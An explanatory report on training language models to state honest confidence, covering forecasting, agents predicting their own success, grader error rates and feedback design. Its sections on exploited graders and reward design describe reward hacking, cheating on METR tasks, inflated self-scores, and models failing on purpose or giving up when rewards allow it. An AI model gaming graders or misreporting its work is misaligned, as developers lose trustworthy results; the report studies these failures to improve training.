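ConfTuner provides some evidence that models learn more than just to write smaller numbers. After training the models to give percentages, Li and colleagues asked them to say "high", "medium" or "low" instead. The Llama model's average ROC area was 0.65, slightly below its 0.67 with percentages.

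Trained models can still state confidences that contradict each other. Damani and colleagues had their model answer the same question several times and added up its confidence in the different answers, only one of which could be right. The total was close to 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded 100% on unfamiliar questions. The national security officials, as a group, also gave incompatible answers probabilities that added up to more than 100%.

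Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list several answers at once, each with its own confidence. For a patient who has a fever and is coughing blood, the model might list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. The reward counts the correct answers and subtracts the average Brier penalty. Where only one answer can be right, the confidences may not total more than 100%. On a set of medical cases, the average number of correct diagnoses among three rose from 0.65 to 0.77. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained to give one answer.

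### Questions about the future

Training questions can also come from the news. Researchers ask a model for the chance of an event whose outcome was unknown when its training text was collected, then score the forecast against the outcome. Questions like those in IARPA's forecasting tournament suit this method well. Benjamin Turtel and colleagues used it in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025). Tan and colleagues list event forecasting among the uses of a model's stated confidence.

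A model has no incentive to fail on purpose when it forecasts events it cannot influence. For example, it cannot stop an election from taking place to make a forecast of 0% come true. The Brier score or the logarithmic score can therefore safely be used as the only reward, with no extra point for correctness.

Noise in the outcomes makes calibration difficult to train. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and compare an honest forecast of 70% with an exaggerated one of 90%. If the event happens, the Brier penalty is 0.09 for the honest forecast and 0.01 for the exaggerated one. If it does not, the penalties are 0.49 and 0.81. The honest forecast's penalty is 0.04 lower on average, but the exaggerated forecast scores better 70% of the time. It would take about 80 independent questions like this for the honest forecast's average advantage to be twice its typical random error.

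A model can attempt a mathematics problem six times and succeed on four, which gives a rough estimate of its chance of success. But a real event happens only once, so the training program scores every forecast the model makes about it against that single result. Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec's *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) warns that GRPO, the algorithm behind many of these experiments, causes overconfidence when outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Good calibration on mathematics therefore does not guarantee that the same procedure will produce good forecasts.

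### Predicting success on long tasks

Models increasingly work as agents, completing tasks over many steps. An agent that could predict its own failure could stop or ask for help first. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this ability in models that had not been specially trained to state their confidence. The newest were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, so current models may do better.

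Before attempting 1,140 short programming tasks, every model overestimated how many it would solve. Most predicted which tasks they would solve better than chance. More capable models were no better at predicting their own success, except among Anthropic's Claude models, which became less overconfident as they became more capable.

The researchers then showed models their own failures. Each model received nine offers of work, one at a time, and would gain a dollar if it accepted a task and succeeded or lose a dollar if it accepted and failed. The tasks were chosen so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The model could see earlier offers and results, but it learned the results only of work it had accepted, just as a manager sees only how the people he hired perform.

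All the models remained overconfident, and some hardly changed. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly every offer and made no profit. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time. Its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do.

Relabelling can therefore earn a model money. Suppose a model says 90% for tasks it completes 65% of the time, and 70% for tasks it completes 35% of the time. It accepts both kinds and breaks even. If it subtracts 30 points from both numbers, it will accept only the first kind and earn an average of 30 cents on each. It is no better than before at telling the two kinds apart, but that ability now affects which tasks it accepts. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their stated probabilities, so the inflated probabilities were what cost them money.

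Models' estimates of their chance of success did not reliably improve as they progressed through a task. In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software problems and estimated their chance of success after each action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. Only four models were significantly better at the end than at the start at distinguishing the problems they would solve from those they would not. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

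*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that agents that had seen a proposed solution were less well calibrated than agents that estimated their chance of success before any attempt. A tendency to favour their own work did not explain the agents' overconfidence.

Training on outcomes can improve such estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on ALFWorld, a set of text-based simulated household tasks. At every step, the agent stated its chance of completing the task. When the attempt ended, the program scored each estimate against the result, with a Brier penalty and a small bonus for varied or moderate numbers.

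Calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent lowering its stated confidence overall, from an average of 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts. Stating 5.7% at every step would have given a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

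The first three steps are a better test, because about a fifth of them belonged to successful attempts. The area under the ROC curve for these three steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Hathidara then separated two abilities that this figure combines: recognizing which tasks are hard, and recognizing which attempts at the same task are going wrong.

Training mostly improved the agent's ability to recognize hard tasks. Before training, its most likely opening estimate was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. Afterwards, its opening estimates distinguished tasks it would usually complete from those it would usually fail. The people who forecast inflation, by contrast, never learned which countries were hardest. The agent's ability to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task did not reliably change. Its estimates can therefore help a user decide which tasks to delegate, but not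 whether a particular piece of work has gone wrong.

In a second environment, the text game TextWorld, training did improve the agent's ability to compare attempts at the same task. The gain was largest at the first step, smaller over the first three steps, and absent over the whole attempt. Simpler predictors of success may be hard to beat late in a task. In an earlier test on recorded attempts, Hathidara found that in two of three environments, a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence did.

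## When graders mislead models, and how to design better feedback

A grader checks every attempt a language model makes in training, often within minutes, so the model gets more feedback than any weather forecaster. The grader may be a set of software tests, an answer key or another model, and graders make mistakes. A model rewarded by the Brier score learns to predict the grade it will get, even when that grade is wrong.

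### What a model learns from a faulty grader

Suppose an answer has a chance p of being right. The grader wrongly rejects a share m of right answers and wrongly accepts a share f of wrong ones. The chance that the answer passes is

c = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

The training program receives only the grader's verdict on whether the answer passed. If the model states a confidence q and the grader passes the answer with probability c, the expected Brier penalty is (q − c)² + c(1 − c), which is smallest when q equals c. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) gives the general result that, under any strictly proper scoring rule, the best confidence to report is the grader's expected verdict.

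With p = 0.2, f = 0.2 and m = 0.05,

c = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.35

The model learns to report 35% confidence in work that succeeds 20% of the time. A calibration curve drawn from the grader's verdicts would look perfect, although only 54% of the answers that pass (0.19 out of 0.35) are right.

The same formula can be written as c = f + (1 − f − m)p. In this example, learned confidence always stays between 20% and 95%. The model is overconfident when its true chance is below 80% and underconfident when it is above. A developer who knew both error rates could recover the true chance as (c − f) / (1 − f − m).

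That correction fails if the error rates differ between tasks and the developer knows only the averages. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of success on a task whose tests accept half of all failures, and a 50% chance on a task whose tests accept none. If m is still 0.05, the model will learn to state 59% confidence for the first task and 48% for the second. It then ranks the tasks in the wrong order, and no relabelling of its confidence can fix that.

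Random grading errors can therefore do more harm to confidence than to accuracy. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), training for correctness still succeeds, though more slowly, as long as f and m add up to less than 1. One of the 58 studies of grading errors reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reversed the verdicts on 40% of the training questions. The model trained on them still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct verdicts. But at that error rate, if a model could not tell which questions had reversed verdicts, a Brier reward would train it to keep its confidence between 40% and 60%, however easy or hard the question.

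The next table applies the formula to error rates from Gupta and Joshi's survey.

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Learned confidence if the true chance is 20% | Learned confidence if the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 18% | 81% |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 44% | 79% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 14% | 55% |

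Replacing a rule-based checker with a language model could therefore make an underconfident model badly overconfident on hard questions. The survey covers effects on accuracy and reward but not on stated confidence, so these figures are predictions.

### How often graders are wrong

The most detailed audit of a training set examined SWE-Gym, a public collection of programming tasks. Each task pairs a report of a real software problem with hidden tests taken from the change that fixed it. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two AI models look for tests that might reject a correct fix. The researchers counted an error only when the tests rejected a reasonable alternative fix that one of the models had written.

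Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that could reject correct work. In one, the problem report asked for a warning message without specifying its wording, but the test required the original programmer's exact sentence. Many correct fixes happen to match what the tests require, so the 55% is not the share of correct fixes that the tests reject.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 1,854 different patches (proposed code changes) that had passed the tests on tasks without this fault. At least 26% were wrong because they broke something that had worked before, and another 37% were undetermined. About half of the model's attempts on such tasks passed. If a quarter of those passes were wrong, they would make up 12.5% of all attempts. Together with the 50% that failed the tests, that makes 62.5% of attempts that were really failures. Wrong passes would then be a fifth of all failures, the value of f used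 above.

Other audits found fewer errors. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked 873 passing attempts that differed from the reference fix, taken from the data used to train one public coding agent. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% of them wrong, and 5.4% in another training set. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it failed on a case the problem report described, a narrower definition than Zhang and colleagues used.

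Tests for short, self-contained problems can be quite accurate. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) took 216 patches that had passed a benchmark's tests and submitted them to the official judge of LeetCode, a programming-practice site. The judge rejected only four. The same paper cites a false-positive rate of 6.5% for programs written from scratch.

Answer keys contain mistakes too. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, researchers found that 16% of a model's supposedly wrong answers were right. Rule-based checkers of mathematics answers nearly always reject wrong answers, but they also reject 7% to 14% of right ones, often because of formatting. On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of right answers.

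### Code that passes tests but fails human review

Tests can also measure something accurately and still miss much of what users want. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a small comparison in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the model's patches, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to use. Those four needed an average of 26 more minutes of work. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, but only one had a fault in its main function.

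In a larger comparison published in March, METR (2026) had four maintainers of three software projects review 296 patches by AI models without being told who had written them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before, and approved only 68% of these. Even after METR adjusted for this strictness, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

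Only some of those rejections are grading errors. Some patches did not fix the problem or broke other code, but others worked and were badly written. f is fairly low if success means "the program now works" and much higher if it means "the project would accept this change". A model trained on test results could be well calibrated for one meaning and overconfident for the other.

The newest model in the March study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each model had one attempt with no chance to respond to comments. Current models may write code that maintainers would accept more often. But that alone would not correct their confidence, because the tests would still not measure whether a maintainer would accept the code.

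### Graders that models exploit

Models can learn to produce work that passes a grader's checks without accomplishing the task. In June, METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model on METR's standard setup. Some of its attempts exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task ruled out. METR was trying to estimate the length of tasks the model could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

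Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment, researchers planted a flaw that made the grader accept any answer containing a particular word. A model trained with this grader answered 0.6% of questions correctly, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound grader. When the researchers made a flaw work only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

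Rewarding honest confidence does not protect against exploits of the grader. Under the reward that Damani and colleagues used, an attempt scores c² on average, where c is its chance of passing. With the error rates in the first example, an honest attempt with a 60% chance of being right passes 65% of the time and scores 0.42. An exploit that passes 95% of the time scores 0.90, and the model does best by stating 95% confidence in worthless work.

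*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes the evidence on whether stronger models exploit graders more as mixed. Most of the comparisons it covers found that they do, though some companies' models were exceptions. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite. It measures exploitation on long programming tasks by how much better agents do on visible tests of single features than on hidden tests that combine those features. That gap can also include ordinary mistakes in making the features work together.

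### Other mismatches between training and use

A model's experience can be unrepresentative in several ways, even when its grader is perfect. Similarly, a manager with complete records of the people they hired can't tell from those records how the rejected applicants would have done.

**Checkable work.** Models are easiest to train on tasks that a program can grade. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents used business software to carry out a company's tasks. They almost always reported success, even when they had broken company policy. The software produced an error message when their code was faulty, but rarely when their decisions were. The paper's explanation is that training on code teaches agents to consider a task complete once their program runs. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the agents' training to test it.

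**Missing hard tasks.** Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, because every attempt earns 0 and a reward for correctness alone has nothing to reinforce. Suppose a model solves 60% of the remaining tasks, but 30% of the tasks it gets in use are ones it can't solve, and it can't tell which. Its stated confidence will average 60%, but it will succeed only 42% of the time (60% of the other 70%).

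**Longer work.** A model that completes each step correctly 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without an error only 36% of the time. A model that learned how confident to be from short tasks may not account for this drop. In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 wrote large programs and overestimated their scores on hidden tests by an average of 20 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50%.

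Errors also carry over from one stage of a long project to the next. *FeatureArc* (2026) describes agents that added features to a program in stages and wrote their own tests. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, it passed the hidden tests 53% of the time, compared with 25% after a failed stage. Neither study compared short and long versions of the same tasks, so length may not be the only cause.

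**Changing ability.** A model's chance of success rises during training, so an estimate made at the start goes out of date. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets confidence targets from the original model's success rate on each question. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), Bottman and Oblomkov trained a model on logic problems, and the share of its attempted proofs that were valid rose from 66% to 77%. If they had fixed its confidence target at the start, the model would have finished 11 points underconfident. Learning to state confidence may also change a model's ability, so *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures both.

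Graders can also get worse as models improve. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a grader without an answer key rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes are more convincing. That would raise f, the share of wrong answers the grader accepts, from 0.32 to 0.83. If a developer measured f only at the start and used it to correct the model's confidence, the correction would soon be far too small.

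### Define success precisely

Many programming tasks lack a definition of success as exact as the one American weather forecasters had for rain. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, were broken. Some tests required details the instructions never mentioned, and others let incomplete work pass.

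Clearer instructions help models. When Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirements to faulty tasks, the number of successes in eight attempts rose by 2.1 on average, while it did not change on tasks they left alone. On one task, adding a single sentence raised the number of successes from zero to seven.

They then trained a small model on 512 audited tasks and another on 512 original tasks of similar difficulty. The model trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. Only 42 of the audited tasks had new instructions, so most of the gain probably came from removing and replacing faulty tasks. The experiment measured accuracy, and the effect of clearer definitions on models' calibration is untested.

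*SpecGuard* (2026) presents a method for finding some faults before any model attempts a task. The method translates the task's description and tests into the proof-checking language Lean, then tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. Such a proof is reliable evidence of a fault in the original task only if the translation is accurate.

### Audit a random sample with a stronger check

A developer can estimate a model's true success rate by checking some of its work more carefully, for example with expert reviewers. The sample must include work that failed the ordinary grader. Suppose 35% of attempts pass, as in the first example, and reviewers examine 100 random passes and 200 random failures. They would expect to find about 54 real successes among the passes and 3 among the failures. The estimated success rate is

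0.35 × 0.54 + 0.65 × 0.015 = 20%

with a typical error of about 2 percentage points. This is the equivalent of hiring a few rejected applicants at random.

A developer cannot skip the careful check by asking another model to judge everything. *The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that a judge without access to any true answers cannot guarantee a useful estimate of another model's calibration error, however capable the judge is. This is a worst-case result, so a strong judge may still be right nearly all the time, but a developer needs confirmed answers to know whether it is.

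The result also depends on how strong the check is. Rajan had AI models search for patches that passed a task's tests but behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22% of 49 tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 58%. Rajan also found that the reference fix failed 62% of the extra tests an AI model wrote, so developers should run such tests on known correct work before relying on them. But AI judgment can be a good, inexpensive filter. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, a single model's judgment matched the final verdict on 91% or 95% of tasks, depending on the model.

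Random sampling works better for measurement than for training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi reviewed, models trained on their own majority answers eventually collapsed. Correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented the collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, some exploitable flaws in the grader made learning stall and others made it collapse. With a trusted grader on every tenth training step, learning that had stalled only slowed. Preventing collapse required a trusted grader on every second step, and the model still kept producing the exploit.

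### Score confidence against the audit

If the Brier penalty uses the audited outcome instead of the ordinary grader's verdict, the model does best by stating p, its true chance of success. Weather services similarly scored every forecaster against the official gauge. This rule rests on arithmetic and on experience with people, but it is untested on models.

If a model earns a point for passing the ordinary grader and loses a Brier penalty based on the audit, it can sometimes earn more by failing on purpose. In the first example, an honest attempt earns 0.35 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence incurs no penalty and earns 0.20 on average, if the grader accepts it as often as any other wrong answer. Failing on purpose earns more whenever p is less than f + m. A developer can avoid this by using the audited outcome for both parts of the reward on audited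 tasks, and rewarding only correctness on the rest.

A developer with few audits could use them to estimate f and m, then correct for the grader's errors by formula. The evidence from training models for correctness is mixed. Gupta and Joshi report that such a correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the grader was rejecting right answers because of their format. The correction failed when the wrong labels resembled the model's own mistakes, even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

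### Include impossible tasks

Training a model only on solvable tasks doesn't teach it to state a confidence near zero. Impossible tasks can teach this if training uses a Brier penalty. A failed attempt with stated confidence q loses q², so stating a lower confidence reduces the penalty. Damani and colleagues' work with altered HotpotQA questions, many of which lacked necessary information, is partial evidence that this works. The approach is untested on long programming tasks.

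Impossible tasks also reveal cheating. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) used tasks whose tests had been changed so that no correct solution could pass, and counted every pass as an exploit. The researchers had to audit these tasks too, and discarded 54 of 348 in one set and 66 of 348 in another because the benchmark's changes had broken the test files.

Giving a model a fixed reward for saying that a task is impossible is risky. If that reward is 0.3 and a correct solution earns 1, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving up on every task it has less than a 30% chance of solving. Bottman and Oblomkov studied a related problem by asking models whether short programs were correct. A model received a fixed reward for answering "correct", which nobody checked, and a larger one for answering "buggy" with an example that exposed the bug. When the larger reward was too small, models stopped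 reporting bugs. When the larger reward's expected value was three times the fixed reward, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. Developers who plant impossible tasks know which tasks are impossible, so they can avoid rewarding false reports.

The proportion of impossible tasks in training also matters. Suppose they make up half of training but a tenth of real work, and the model solves 60% of the other tasks. If it cannot recognize the impossible ones, it will learn to report 30% confidence but succeed 54% of the time in real work. People who trained on hard questions became similarly underconfident when given easier ones. The advice to match the proportion in training to that in real use comes from those human studies and is untested on models.

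### Keep unfamiliar tasks for testing

Using separate test tasks is the best supported of these rules. The mathematics model that Wu and colleagues trained still overestimated its knowledge of obscure facts, which more mathematics questions would not have revealed.

Training scores can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues removed the tasks that the model never solved from their original training set. Training on the remaining tasks produced the highest reward of all their sets, but no more improvement on new tasks than the unfiltered set. In another version, they added tests that caught a quarter of the wrong patches. Training reward fell on the tasks with new tests, while performance on separate benchmarks did not change detectably. But those benchmarks used their original tests, which also accept some wrong patches, so they could not show whether the model had learned to write fewer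 wrong patches. Test tasks therefore need a better grader as well as unfamiliar content.

### Use delayed outcomes where they exist

For some work, later outcomes show its quality better than any test can. A maintainer accepts or rejects a code change, for example, and the project may have to remove an accepted change months later because it caused a fault. Researchers already use delayed outcomes to train models to forecast events. The idea of using them to train a model's confidence in its own work comes from human studies and is untested.

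Feedback from these outcomes is selective, because a project learns whether a change causes trouble only if it accepts the change. Reviewers may also check work more carefully when the model said it was unsure, and fix it, which would make the low confidence look mistaken. By the time the results arrive, a newer model with different abilities may have replaced the one that did the work. Delayed outcomes may therefore be more useful for finding which kinds of bad work the grader accepts than for setting the new model's confidence directly.
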